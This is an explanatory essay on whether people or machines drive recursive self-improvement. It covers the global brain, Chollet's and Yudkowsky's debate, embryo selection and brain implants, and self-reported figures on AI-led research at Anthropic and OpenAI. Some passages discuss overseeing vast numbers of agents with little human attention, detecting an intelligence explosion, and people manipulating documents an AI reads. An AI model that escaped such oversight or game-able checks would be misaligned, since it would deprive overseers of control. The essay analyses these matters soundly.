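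This account of history is largely right, but it may not imply a limit on machines, because a large enough population of machines might also be a society.

### The global brain

Heylighen, a Belgian cyberneticist, uses "global brain" to mean the network of all people, computers, knowledge bases and communication links. According to his historical review, *Conceptions of a Global Brain*, this network already makes decisions, solves problems and discovers ideas, and no individual, organisation or machine controls it. In *Promises and Perils on the Road to an Omnipotent Global Intelligence*, Heylighen (2013) predicted that superhuman intelligence would belong to all people and artifacts together, not to one AI system. Vinge's network route is similar, but Heylighen says more about how the network would improve.

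In the abstract of a talk called *The Global Brain*, Heylighen described his mechanism as self-organisation, in which people and devices make discoveries and reinforce some of them. Suppose a programmer posts a repair for a common software fault. Other people find it useful and link to it, search engines rank it higher, and the next person with the same fault finds it in seconds. The network now solves the problem faster, though nobody planned this. The same process can also strengthen a false rumour. It works for the repair because people can see whether the fault goes away, but many questions have no such check.

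Heylighen also criticised Chalmers directly in *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012). He argued that intelligence depends on constant, rich contact with the outside world through senses and actions, so it could not arise in a closed system. This is a good objection to a program that rewrites its own code and never tests the results on anything outside itself. But a program that searches the internet or controls laboratory equipment is not closed, and the argument doesn't show that people must provide the contact.

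The global brain is hard to test because its definition includes everyone and everything online. Last (2020), in *Global Brain*, treats it as a future "distributed singularity", while *From LLMs to the Global Brain* asks whether one is already here. If a laboratory's AI designed its own successor, Heylighen could credit the global brain, since the laboratory is part of the network. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel expects early general AI systems to join people and simpler programs in such a network, and the network to become superintelligent. As with Kurzweil's merged minds, whether people or machines drive the network's progress depends on how much that progress would slow without each.

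### Shalizi's singularity in the past

In *The Singularity in Our Past Light-Cone*, the statistician Shalizi (2010) claimed that the singularity had already happened: it was the industrial revolution, or the "long nineteenth century", and it was over by the close of 1918. The period had the features expected of a singularity, including exponential growth in technology that even geniuses failed to predict, a disorienting change in human life and the fusion of people with machines. It also produced markets and modern bureaucracies, vast inhuman systems for processing information that kept expanding and took little account of the people inside them.

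Shalizi called this idea a "semi-crank pet notion", but it is a good answer to anyone who defines the singularity by speed or unpredictability. It does not meet Vinge's definition, which requires greater-than-human intelligence. Shalizi wrote that markets and bureaucracies are not intelligent in the sense in which people experience intelligence. In a talk the same year, Vinge maintained that the singularity would differ in kind from earlier advances such as the Industrial Revolution.

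The proposed dates have also changed. The economic historian Brad DeLong, who reprinted Shalizi's post, divides the transformation into a stage from 1750 to 1870 that opened up the possibilities and one from 1870 to 2010 that set the patterns. In 2026, Shalizi and the political scientist Henry Farrell wrote in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Social Technology* that the singularity began two centuries ago and that AI is another stage of a "Long Industrial Revolution". Shalizi had earlier described a singularity that ended by 1918, so the new account turned a past event into a continuing process. It fits history better, but it no longer identifies a single break.

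In both versions, people do the work without being fully in control. A clerk can follow every rule of her office without understanding what the office does to the economy. If losing control to a larger system is enough to count as a singularity, then the singularity did not require thinking machines.

### Chollet and Chiang on civilisation

François Chollet, the AI researcher who created the Keras programming library, published his case against a self-improving mind in November 2017. His critics know the essay as "The impossibility of intelligence explosion", but his site lists it as "The Implausibility of Intelligence Explosion".

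Chollet argued that intelligence is always fitted to a body, an environment and a culture. A human brain in an octopus's body might not survive more than a few days, and a gifted child born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. People today can solve harder problems mostly because civilisation gives them books, mathematics and computers. He concluded that a superhuman brain in a human body would achieve little more than a clever person does now.

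Chollet also thought that civilisation had been improving itself for a long time without exploding. Science uses its own results to make further discoveries, but he judged that physics had advanced about as much between 1950 and 2000 as between 1900 and 1950. In the AI Podcast's *Scientific Progress is Not Exponential*, he accepted that recursive self-improvement is real but expected bottlenecks to keep it from exploding.

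Chiang, a science-fiction writer, reached a similar conclusion in his 2021 New Yorker essay "Why Computers Won't Make Themselves Smarter". De Vries, in *Until Its Time Comes*, quotes his claim that recursive self-improvement takes place "at the level of human civilization as a whole". Scientists build on each other's work, and Chiang used the Manhattan Project to illustrate how many people a single invention may depend on.

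De Vries mostly agreed but objected that nobody develops AI in isolation. Search engines learn from the people who use them, and neural networks learn from data people produce. This makes AI part of civilisation's loop, which is consistent with Chiang's main claim. It also leaves open how much of the loop AI could take over.

On control, Chiang worried more about owners than about machines. Olsen quotes him in *Ted Chiang Publishes Article in New Yorker, Appears on Ezra Klein Show* as saying that most fears about technology are best understood as fears about how capitalism will use it. A company could use machines against people's interests whether or not the machines had designed themselves.

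### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky answered Chollet almost line by line in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He agreed that no method works best in every possible world, but thought some methods work in many more situations than others. His example was Laplace's rule of succession, a formula for predicting a coin that may be biased. After *M* heads and *N* tails, the chance of heads on the next toss is:

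(*M* + 1) / (*M* + *N* + 2)

Laplace's rule puts the chance of heads at 5/6 after four heads and no tails, and at about two-thirds after 150 heads and 75 tails. Someone who always answers "73 per cent" will be exactly right about coins with a 73 per cent chance of heads and wrong about the rest. Laplace's rule does almost as well on those coins after a couple of hundred tosses, and it can learn about other coins too. A person is more general still, because she would also notice if heads and tails alternated. Human intelligence can therefore be specialised in some sense and still be much more general than an octopus's, and a machine's could be even more general.

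His main evidence about culture was AlphaGo Zero, a DeepMind program. Human Go players learn from masters and from a long record of earlier games. AlphaGo Zero started with only the rules and surpassed every human player after playing against itself for three days. This shows that a machine can sometimes do without an inherited culture. But Go is as easy to score as chess, and the program could play nearly five million practice games in that time. A program that develops drugs could not run clinical trials that quickly.

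Yudkowsky also cited a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov beat thousands of people who discussed the position online and voted on each move. He took this as a sign that people combine their abilities inefficiently, because speech is slow. However, Kasparov had learned from generations of other players, so his win is better evidence that one highly trained member of a community can beat a poorly organised crowd.

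Chollet wrote that human brains were never a significant bottleneck in designing AI. Yudkowsky imagined researchers who thought 1,000 times faster while their computers stayed the same, and guessed that progress might become 50 times faster. If only the computers were 1,000 times faster, he expected progress to become at most five times faster.

By Amdahl's law, a 50-fold gain from faster thinking would require thinking to make up about 98 per cent of the work, while a gain close to fivefold from faster computers would require computing to make up about 80 per cent. These shares cannot both be true of the same fixed list of tasks. The guesses fit together better if researchers can change how they work, and Yudkowsky expected the faster thinkers to run smaller experiments. Even a fivefold gain from faster thinking would contradict Chollet, but nobody has been able to test this.

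They also disagreed about the historical record. Chollet compared AI with older feedback loops, such as investment and the growth of military empires. Yudkowsky replied that a nuclear weapon is a feedback loop too, so slow loops elsewhere do not make a fast one safe. He also cited the exponential growth of world output against Chollet's claim that progress is linear. But output measures production rather than discovery, and Yudkowsky broadly agreed that recent science had not accelerated. He blamed human bureaucracy, which he did not expect to slow a single unified machine.

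### Whether machines could form a research community

Chollet and Chiang are right that a genius without teachers, books or colleagues would achieve little. The same might be true of a lone machine, but that doesn't imply that its colleagues would have to be people. Yudkowsky saw little practical difference between one agent and a hundred that behave coherently towards a goal.

A research community needs people or machines to do the work, a stock of knowledge, some variety of opinion, and equipment for testing ideas. Running more copies of a machine could supply the workers, as long as there were enough computers. Like Hanson's emulated engineers, the copies would start with everything the original had learned.

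Copying agents increases their number more easily than their variety. If 11 reviewers each judge a proof wrongly 30 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is wrong only about 8 per cent of the time. If the reviewers are identical programs that all make the same mistakes, the majority is wrong 30 per cent of the time, however many copies there are. Developers could add variety by training different models or giving copies different information, but the number of agents alone is a poor guide to how well they would check one another.

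Equipment is also a limit. Vinding, in *When Machines Improve Machines*, argues that a million times as many agents writing software would soon run short of hardware and energy, so the question becomes whether the whole economy can grow explosively. This is a strong reason to expect a slower process. But people would not necessarily remain the researchers, since they could end up running the power stations while machines did the research.

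Past progress has been collective, which is good evidence against runaway self-improvement by an isolated mind, but much weaker evidence against runaway self-improvement by a population of machines with access to laboratories and factories.

When AI agents interact online, it can be hard to tell who is contributing. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an early example, Moltbook, a social media site for AI agents that launched in January 2026. An agent belonging to Matt Schlicht supposedly wrote its code. A related paper, posted to a site called clawXiv under the name JiroWatanabe, compared agents' minds to "rain, not river" because each new instance starts without memories of earlier episodes. JiroWatanabe may have been an agent, several agents or a person pretending to be one.

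If the comparison is right, agents would have to write down what they learn, as people do, in order to build up a culture. They would also need a way to check whether what they write is true, because upvotes show only that a paper is popular.

### AI models as social technologies

In *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies* (2025), Farrell, Shalizi, the psychologist Alison Gopnik and the sociologist James Evans dispute the idea that large models are independent agents. They compare the models to print, markets and bureaucracies, which let people use information that others have gathered. A market price, for example, summarises what thousands of producers know, and a buyer can act on it without knowing the details. A language model similarly compresses an enormous amount of human writing and loses some of it.

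On this view, what the model produces is still the work of people. Someone who asks a chatbot for a job application letter is dealing indirectly with thousands of earlier applicants and with the workers who rated the model's answers. Control is less evenly shared, because a few companies own the large models, and those companies may take most of the benefits.

In their Knight First Amendment Institute essay, Farrell and Shalizi used the grain trade of nineteenth-century Chicago to show how a summary can shift power. Standard grades let buyers trade grain without inspecting it. But grain elevator owners could mix good grain with worse so that the whole batch just qualified for a higher grade, and farmers felt cheated. Similarly, if senior Chinese officials used AI reports to judge their subordinates, the subordinates might learn to manipulate the documents the AI read. Who gains control depends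 on the details of such contests and on the model's ability.

The systems of 2026 support part of this account. Language models still start from human writing and state falsehoods fluently. But the 2025 article also says that large models have no conception of truth and that scaling them up will not make them agents. Developers have since relied more on training models by trial and error on problems whose answers a program can check, so the models learn from what worked as well as from human writing. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind solved five of the six new problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Many systems can now write a program, run it, read the error message and try again.

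Farrell and colleagues allowed that future systems might find things out for themselves, but thought that current ones were very far from doing so. That judgement looks weaker in mathematics and programming, where results are easy to check, than in fields that need physical experiments. Calling a model a social technology also does not determine how much work it can take over, since a corporation is a social arrangement and can design computers.

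### AI as normal technology

The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor focused on how technology reaches its users, distinguishing invention, innovation and diffusion in their 2025 essay "AI as Normal Technology". In an example from the review site Jotwell, a new language model is an invention, a legal research tool built on it is an innovation, and getting law firms to adopt the tool is diffusion. Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to take decades because organisations have to change how they work.

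"AI as Normal Technology" puts AI in the same category as electricity and the internet, so "normal" does not mean unimportant. In a guide published in September 2025, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor added that it doesn't mean mundane or predictable either. They expect people to stay in control and to spend more and more of their work directing and supervising AI. People would then still drive progress, at least by choosing its aims.

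People have taken up chatbots quickly. OpenAI reported about 800 million weekly users of ChatGPT in October 2025. But Narayanan and Kapoor argue that many people can use a technology without using it much. Their essay cites a survey in which 40 per cent of American adults had used generative AI, but for only 0.5 to 3.5 per cent of working hours. These figures predate the agents of 2026, which can work for much longer without help.

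oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, objects that they move too easily from gradual effects to continuity with past technologies, and from there to the conclusion that AI is normal. A technology could spread slowly and still require new technical methods to control it.

Diffusion also matters least inside an AI laboratory, where researchers who build a better programming model can use it the same day. *Understanding AI as a social technology* notes that the essay is often contrasted with "AI 2027", a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others in which AI speeds up AI research within one company long before most of the economy has changed. Slow adoption by law firms would not prevent this, just as farmers who still used oxen did not slow Intel, but a shortage of money, chips or electricity could.

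### A social intelligence explosion

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion*, expect an intelligence explosion, but think it almost certainly won't take the form of one giant mind improving itself. They argue that earlier explosions connected individuals in new ways. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups, and language let knowledge build up over generations. A Sumerian scribe who kept grain accounts did not understand their effect on the whole economy, so the accounting system could do more than he could.

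Evans also co-wrote the 2025 article that denied that large models were agents. The new paper describes most participants in the next explosion as non-biological minds. Agents can already copy themselves, divide up a task and combine the results. The authors expect eight billion people to work with hundreds of billions, and eventually trillions, of agents.

Their evidence includes a study of DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, reasoning models that work through a problem in text before answering. This text often resembled a debate in which different voices questioned and corrected one another. When the researchers encouraged these exchanges, accuracy on hard problems improved. Developers had not trained the models to debate, but the behavior became more common when training rewarded correct answers.

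This supports the idea that reasoning benefits from disagreement, but it weakens the case that machines need a human society. If one model can produce several useful points of view, a single machine may contain some of the community that Chollet and Chiang thought it lacked. But those points of view still come from the same model, so they may share its mistakes. A large number of agents also doesn't guarantee a plural society. If one company ran a billion copies of its model towards one goal, outsiders might struggle to tell them from the giant mind that Evans and colleagues reject.

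They look to institutions as a model for controlling agents. A court can function with different people as judge, lawyer and jury because each role has rules. They propose similar roles for agents, so that a labour department's AI might check a company's hiring program for discrimination, and other AI systems would check the department. They think training each model separately with human feedback would not work for billions of agents.

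In this account, people remain in the loop, but they may not have enough attention to supervise much of the work. If there were a trillion agents, there would be 125 for every person on Earth. Someone who spent an eight-hour day supervising her share would have less than four minutes for each. People might still write the rules and decide the hardest cases, but machines would do most of the work, probably including the design of better machines.

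## Enhanced people as the alternative to machines

In the most literal human-driven account, people improve the human brain itself, and the more intelligent people who result find the next way to increase intelligence. The philosopher David Pearce, who discussed posthumans in the 2012 volume, imagined people rewriting their own genes with the help of narrow AI, with each improvement making the next one easier.

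In *SRG 4*, an online reading group on Bostrom's *Superintelligence*, one reader rewrote Good's argument with "person" in place of "machine": an ultraintelligent person could improve people better than anyone else could, so an intelligence explosion would follow. Another reader replied that an ultraintelligent wasp might outdo every other wasp at everything and still be unable to build a simple computer. Good's original argument has the same gap, since being better than all others at a task doesn't guarantee being able to do it well enough. The human version is also limited because an improved person usually has to be born and grow up first.

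### Choosing among embryos

In IVF, doctors fertilise several eggs in a laboratory and transfer an embryo to the womb. Clinics already test a few cells from each embryo for diseases caused by a single gene. Intelligence depends on thousands of genetic variants with tiny effects, so a laboratory adds those effects into a "polygenic score", and the parents choose the embryo with the highest score. This requires knowing how the variants correlate with intelligence test results, but not how they work.

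Shulman and Bostrom (2014), in *Embryo Selection for Cognitive Enhancement*, estimated how much this could raise IQ.

| Selection | Average gain in IQ points |
|---|---|
| Best of 2 embryos | 4.2 |
| Best of 10 | 11.5 |
| Best of 100 | 18.8 |
| Best of 1,000 | 24.3 |
| Best of 10, over 5 generations | Less than 65 |
| Best of 10, over 10 generations | Less than 130 |

A simulation of 10 million couples used a standard deviation of 7.5 IQ points among one couple's embryos, as the blog post *Choose the best of your virtual children* (2016) explains. The best of ten embryos is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, a gain of 11.5 points (1.54 × 7.5). The best of a hundred is only 2.5 standard deviations above, so ninety more embryos add about seven points. Selecting over several generations works better because each generation starts from a higher average and shuffles the genes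 again. The largest figures are hard to interpret because nobody has ever had an IQ 130 points above the average.

The table also assumes a score that captures the effects of all the common variants involved, but real scores are much less accurate. In *Embryo Selection For Intelligence*, Gwern used a lower estimate of how much common variants matter and calculated that selecting the best of ten embryos could gain at most 9 points. With the scores available in 2019 and a typical number of embryos, the gain would have been about 2.5 points.

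Polygenic scores have improved since then, but their usefulness for choosing among embryos depends on how well they predict differences between siblings. According to the review *Screening embryos for polygenic disease risk*, they can be much worse at this than at predicting differences between unrelated people, mainly for cognitive and behavioural traits. Part of a score's apparent success comes from ancestry and home environment, which one couple's embryos would share.

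*Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* (2026) therefore tested a new score on siblings, including 4,642 pairs from the UK Biobank health study. After correcting for the inaccuracy of short tests, it found a within-family association of about 0.45. If that means 0.45 standard deviations of ability for each standard deviation of score, the best of ten embryos would gain about 7 points, since one couple's embryos vary about 0.71 times as much as the population:

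1.54 × 0.71 × 0.45 × 15 ≈ 7

The score underlies a commercial product, but the paper reports that its findings also held for a predictor built from public data.

A more sceptical analysis, *Science fictions are outpacing science facts for polygenic embryo selection*, estimates a gain of about 6 points from selecting among ten embryos, and compares this with the difference of about 8 points between one person's scores when they take a test twice. Parents might therefore never notice the gain in their own child. But random test errors average out over many children, so a 6-point gain could still matter to a population.

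Gene editing would change an embryo's DNA directly. Gwern's *Embryo Editing* lists several advantages over embryo selection. For example, if the best embryo fails to implant, parents using selection have to use one with a lower score, while parents using editing can make the same changes to another embryo. But editing requires knowing which variants cause a difference, whereas selection also works with variants that tend to be inherited along with the causal ones.

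### The wait for each generation

Iterated embryo selection would fit many generations of selection into a few years. Scientists would choose the best embryos, take stem cells from them, turn those cells into eggs and sperm within about six months, and combine these to make new embryos for the next round. No child would be born until the last round. The main technical obstacle is making human eggs and sperm from stem cells. According to EA Forum's *Iterated embryo selection*, the median forecaster on Metaculus expected the first birth from such cells by 2033.

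Even then, the child would need more than 20 years to become a researcher. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom allowed five to ten years to collect enough genetic data, ten years for the practice to spread, and 20 to 25 for the children to grow up. That adds up to 35 to 45 years, so he did not expect a significant effect on society before the middle of the century.

The same delay limits the loop. Suppose researchers need ten years to find a better enhancement method, and the children it produces need 25 to grow up and start work on the next one, so that a round takes 35 years. If the enhanced researchers work ten times as fast, the next round still takes 26 years, and no increase in their intelligence can bring it below 25. New methods could reach clinics every year, but the people inventing them would belong to an earlier generation. At Kurzweil's sixteen-month doubling time, the computing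 power that a dollar buys would grow about 440,000-fold over the same 25 years.

Enhancing adults would avoid the wait, but Bostrom thought it would be harder and less powerful. Gene therapy would have to reach a huge number of cells in an adult brain, whereas editing an embryo affects only a few cells and can influence how the brain develops. He doubted that a drug could make a healthy person dramatically more intelligent.

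Bostrom concluded that biological enhancement was clearly feasible and could eventually produce a weak form of superintelligence, but that machines would probably reach superintelligence first. Machines also have a much higher limit. Transistors already worked ten million times faster than neurons. In The Conversation's *Five ways the superintelligence revolution might happen*, he added that enhancement would lead machines to overtake people sooner, because more intelligent people would make faster progress in computer science. He still found enhancement perhaps the most attractive route, since more competent people would oversee the change.

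According to an article in Nautilus, people would do better than machines because genomics would let human intelligence advance rapidly too, and because ethical concerns would limit experiments on machines once they reached the human level. Those limits could slow machine development, but experiments on children already face stricter ones. Genomics can also improve selection methods much faster than it can shorten childhood.

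### Brain interfaces

An implant could work in an adult, so there would be no need to wait for a generation to grow up. In 1993, Vinge wrote that a direct link carrying even 100 bits per second would greatly help stroke patients who otherwise had to communicate through menus. He thought a connection to the optic nerve might carry about a million bits per second, but only if surgeons could place an enormous web of electrodes very precisely.

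In a trial reported in 2025, a woman who had lost her speech after a stroke communicated at about 47 words per minute through electrodes on the surface of her brain. Her system had a vocabulary of 1,024 words, so each word carried at most ten bits, and her rate was at most about 8 bits per second. A man with motor neurone disease, whose results also came out in 2025, averaged about 56 words per minute at home and kept a full-time job. At ten bits per word, that is about 9 bits per second.

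Both rates are less than a tenth of Vinge's figure, yet the implants were very useful because the alternatives were so slow. People usually talk at around 150 words per minute, or 25 bits per second by the same calculation, so the implants restored only part of a lost ability. A link that carried 100 bits per second would be four times as fast as talking, but a healthy person would benefit only if she could think of things to say four times as fast.

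Getting information into the brain is even less of a problem. Bostrom pointed out that the retina transmits nearly 10 million bits per second and is connected to a visual cortex that can interpret them. Someone reading 250 words per minute takes in only about 40 bits of text per second, far less than her eyes can transmit. A faster connection would help her only if something also improved her ability to understand what came through it. Bostrom argued that an implant able to do this for most of the brain would itself be a human-level AI, which could run just as well outside a skull. The same objection applies to Kurzweil's planned merger.

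Bostrom found one case in which an implant improved memory beyond normal ability. Researchers recorded activity in one part of a rat's hippocampus, a region involved in memory, and sent a clear version of the signal to another part. The rat then did better than normal on a simple memory task. But the device only had to distinguish "left lever" from "right lever", and a person with the same problem could write the answer down instead of using an implant.

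### Yudkowsky's change of plan

In 1998, Yudkowsky saw enhanced people mainly as a backup plan for writing a seed AI. Two years later he co-founded the institute that became MIRI, initially to build a seed AI as soon as possible. He stopped rushing after concluding that a more intelligent machine would not necessarily have good aims, and turned to "Friendly AI", AI designed to have aims that are good for people. MIRI (2013) still introduced him as "the foremost researcher on Friendly AI and recursive self-improvement".

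MIRI's *New Paper* (2013) said that iterated embryo selection might be the only kind of intelligence amplification, apart from brain emulation, powerful enough to substantially change the odds of getting Friendly AI first. But the institute did not know whether it would raise or lower those odds. More intelligent people might be wiser, but they might also speed up ordinary AI more than Friendly AI, because work on ordinary AI is easier to divide among many researchers.

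Yudkowsky later supported enhancement, provided that AI development stops first. The Argument's *If someone builds it, will everyone die?* summarises his 2025 book with Nate Soares, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, as arguing that life on Earth will end if companies build AI that is smarter than people at everything. In *Why would making humans smarter help?*, part of the book's online companion, Yudkowsky and Soares propose enhancing people so that they can solve the alignment problem, which is how to make an AI's aims match what people intend.

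Yudkowsky and Soares compare present researchers to alchemists, who could not tell real knowledge of how to make gold from a convincing mistake. Alchemists could survive their mistakes, but Yudkowsky and Soares think humanity would not survive one about superintelligence. They hope that people one or two steps beyond Einstein or von Neumann would notice when they were fooling themselves and would stop expecting success from ideas that don't work.

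The least certain part of the argument is whether selecting for high IQ would produce people who know when they are wrong. IQ tests don't measure this, and very intelligent people can be good at defending their mistakes. A polygenic score built from such tests might therefore select for the wrong ability. Yudkowsky and Soares themselves say it is very uncertain whether the plan would work, though they think it deserves much more investment.

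Yudkowsky does not expect enhanced people to compete with machines. *Can we enhance humans so they keep pace with AI?* compares the idea to building a cyborg horse with 1908 technology to race a Model T. His reversal is therefore about who should do the work first and how quickly. He still expects machines to be able to outpace people, and enhanced researchers would have the task of building a superintelligence safely. People would drive progress until then, but only if governments kept everyone else from building one sooner.

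### Objections and replies

Human enhancement may take too long. A child born in 2027 would be five years old in October 2032, when Metaculus forecasters expected the first general AI system. A commenter on *New cause area human intelligence amplification* objected that enhancement would come too late if general AI arrived within 15 years, and preferred to work on alignment directly. The post had argued that bringing enhancement forward by ten years would still reduce the risk if AI took 40 or 50 years. Yudkowsky and Soares agree that enhancement cannot outpace AI development, so they want to stop AI development first. With embryo selection, the halt would have to last at least twenty years before the new researchers could begin work, and they might then need decades more.

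It is also unclear whether greater intelligence would make people safer. *HIA and X-risk part 1* (tsvibt, 2025) applies Bostrom's "reversal test" to human intelligence amplification (HIA). If making people less intelligent would not reduce the risk of human extinction, and the present level is unlikely to be exactly the best one, then making them more intelligent probably would reduce it. But someone worried about AI could reject the first premise, since less intelligent people might never manage to build a superintelligence. The argument is stronger if a halt on AI development is already in place, because the extra intelligence then can't go straight into building AI faster.

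Enhancement could also increase inequality, as Vinge had feared. Even small average gains would greatly increase the number of people with very high IQs. If a tenth of parents with average IQs used the current score to choose the best of ten embryos, their children would make up more than a quarter of people with IQs above 145. The score also works less well for some groups. *Interpreting Polygenic Prediction of Cognitive Ability* found that it kept only 66 per cent of its effect in African Americans, which would reduce a 7-point gain to about 5. Public funding could widen access, and data from more varied populations could improve the scores, but neither would happen automatically. Yudkowsky and Soares also take seriously the risk that enhanced people would seize power. They propose choosing people who are already visibly altruistic, enhancing them slowly and putting them in a well-designed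 institution. This safeguard suits adults better than embryos, which have no record of altruism to judge.

The children themselves might be harmed. *HIA and X-risk part 2* notes that raising intelligence could worsen another trait. One version of this worry, in the discussion of *Overview of strong human intelligence amplification methods*, is that evolution would already have made any change that raised intelligence without a drawback, if it could. A reply there is that evolution takes time and may not have finished. The 2026 sibling study found no sign that variants linked to higher ability do substantial harm. But its subjects were within the ordinary range, so it provides little evidence about someone with far more of those variants than anyone has ever had. Evidence about actual embryo selection is weaker still. *A context-specific evaluation of polygenic embryo screening in best-prognosis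 preimplantation genetic testing*, a September 2026 study of breast cancer scores, does not support using such screening on its own in routine care, partly because nobody has established its long-term effects on children's health.

An embryo cannot consent to being selected, but nobody consents to the genes they are born with, so the lack of consent alone does not distinguish selection from ordinary reproduction. A child created to solve the alignment problem has a stronger complaint, because other people planned her career before she was born. She could refuse to do the work, and the plan would have to allow for that.

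Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* compares Yudkowsky and Soares's ideas to eugenics. Twentieth-century eugenics programmes sterilised people by force, whereas parents could choose embryo selection freely. But Bostrom expected strong pressure to adopt it once the results became visible, because parents would see selected children taking places at elite schools and governments would fear falling behind other countries. In surveys cited on the EA Forum, only 13 to 28 per cent of people approved of testing embryos for intelligence. Approval of IVF was also low before the first IVF baby was born in 1978, and then rose dramatically.

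## Automated AI research at the laboratories

AI companies already use their models for part of the work of building the next ones, whereas an embryo selected today could not start work as a researcher before the late 2040s. In 1998, EURISKO was the nearest thing to a working example that Yudkowsky could offer. By 2026, two companies were publishing figures on how much of their research was done by machines, so outsiders could at least partly see whether people or machines were driving the improvement.

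Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and OpenAI decide what to publish and usually do the measuring themselves. *When AI Builds AI*, from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, warns that evidence about automated AI research comes almost entirely from "patchy, voluntary releases" and that an intelligence explosion may be hard to detect or rule out in advance.

### Doing, leading and choosing the work

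In *When AI builds itself*, an Anthropic essay from June 2026, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark judge Claude's progress against the way employees' responsibilities grow at the company. New employees usually get tasks that somebody else has specified, such as repairing an export button. With experience, they get a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and work out the method themselves. The most senior people decide which problems are worth working on.

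A machine does research if it writes code or runs an experiment to a person's specification. It leads the research if a person gives it a goal and supervises while it completes most of the task. It chooses the research if it decides which goals to pursue. Good's loop doesn't strictly need a machine that chooses, since a person could keep telling it to build a better machine. But if people take a long time to choose, they limit the pace of the research as well as setting its aims.

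Favaro and Clark think Claude can match or outperform skilled people at carrying out a well-specified experiment, and can find its own method for reaching an engineering goal. They still see a large gap in choosing goals. In one test that Anthropic repeats for each new model, Claude gets code that trains a small AI model and has to make the code run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about three times faster in May 2025, and Claude Mythos Preview made it about 52 times faster in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make the code four times faster. The 52-fold speedup depends on how inefficient the starting code was, so it doesn't mean Anthropic trains its real models 52 times faster. The comparison between the two Claude models is more useful because both had the same task.

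### What each figure counts

Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic merged in May 2026, up from a low single-digit percentage before February 2025. Anthropic's leaders had given a higher figure, 90 per cent or more, that included scripts and experimental code. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had predicted in March 2025 that AI would be writing 90 per cent of code within three to six months. Seven months later, Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* disputed an earlier version of the leaders' claim, doubting that AI was writing that much code even at Anthropic.

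The share of code written by Claude measures how much of the coding Claude does, but it is a poor guide to how much time engineers save. If an engineer used to spend 10 hours of a 40-hour week typing code and Claude now types all of it, Claude's share is 100 per cent, but she has saved at most a quarter of her week. She also has to spend some of that time reading what Claude wrote. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, but Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity.

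In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced the R&D Automation Index, a measure of how much AI leads AI research. The index uses a scale from 0 to 5 developed by Epoch AI, a research organisation that has also listed more than sixty tasks involved in AI research. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, which Anthropic calls "leads", AI completes most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. At level 5, AI finds a problem, solves it and puts the solution into use without human involvement.

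According to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*, Claude led 26 per cent of Anthropic's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. More than 90 per cent of the work was at level 3 or above, and none was at level 5.

*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (IT之家, 2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its July work records, Slack messages and other documents, and sorted them into 542 categories, 378 of them at the most detailed level. Claude, Anthropic's own model, then investigated how much AI contributed to each kind of task, and a separate Claude model assigned the contribution levels, so the index is Anthropic's rating of its own work.

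The 26 per cent figure can also change suddenly because it counts only tasks at level 4. If a quarter of the work moved from just below that level to just above it, the index would rise almost as much as it has since February, even though no task had changed much. Large improvements in a quarter of the tasks could produce the same rise.

The main claim of OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) is that the company has reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities, judge which results to pursue and decide whether to deploy a system. OpenAI hopes to have an automated AI researcher, still under human supervision, by March 2028.

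OpenAI also reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour in mid-August. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps. The company counts eight hours of an agent's running time as one workday, so an agent running around the clock adds three workdays a day, whatever it achieves. eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* interprets 3.1 as a measure of how much work OpenAI gives to agents, not how many researchers they could replace.

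High-level planning made up a minimal fraction of what OpenAI's agents wrote. The amount of text is a crude measure of how much the agents decided, because a decision to abandon a project may take one sentence and save months of work. But the small share of planning fits the company's statement that people still set the priorities. The agents also needed help with work they had already started. Over six months, people intervened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would have taken a person four to eight hours.

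| Figure | What it measures | Who produced it |
|---|---|---|
| Over 80 per cent of code, May 2026 | Lines merged into Anthropic's codebase | Anthropic |
| 26 per cent of work "led", August 2026 | Tasks Claude mostly completes from a high-level prompt | Anthropic, using Claude's ratings |
| 3.1 agent-workdays, August 2026 | Agents' running time per human workday | OpenAI |
| "Research intern", September 2026 | Ability to do well-defined tasks lasting up to a few days | OpenAI |

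All of these are self-reported, and none directly measures how quickly the models improve.

### What 26 per cent could mean for speed

If the 26 per cent of work that Claude leads took no time, and everything else took as long as before, research would go about 1.35 times as fast (1/0.74, by the formula used for Engelbart's researcher), and a year's research would take just under nine months.

The real gain could be higher or lower, because the index doesn't include how many hours each task takes or how AI affects the other 74 per cent. The table shows how much the result would change under other assumptions.

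| Assumption | Speed of the whole |
|---|---|
| The led work takes no time, and the rest is unchanged | 1.35 times |
| The led work still takes a third as long, because people supervise it | 1.21 times |
| Half of all time is spent waiting for computers, and Claude saves 26 per cent of the other half | 1.15 times |
| The led work takes no time, and another 64 per cent goes twice as fast | 2.4 times |

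The case in the last row is possible because Claude works at level 3 on at least 64 per cent of the tasks. Helping with most of the work could therefore matter more than leading a quarter of it.

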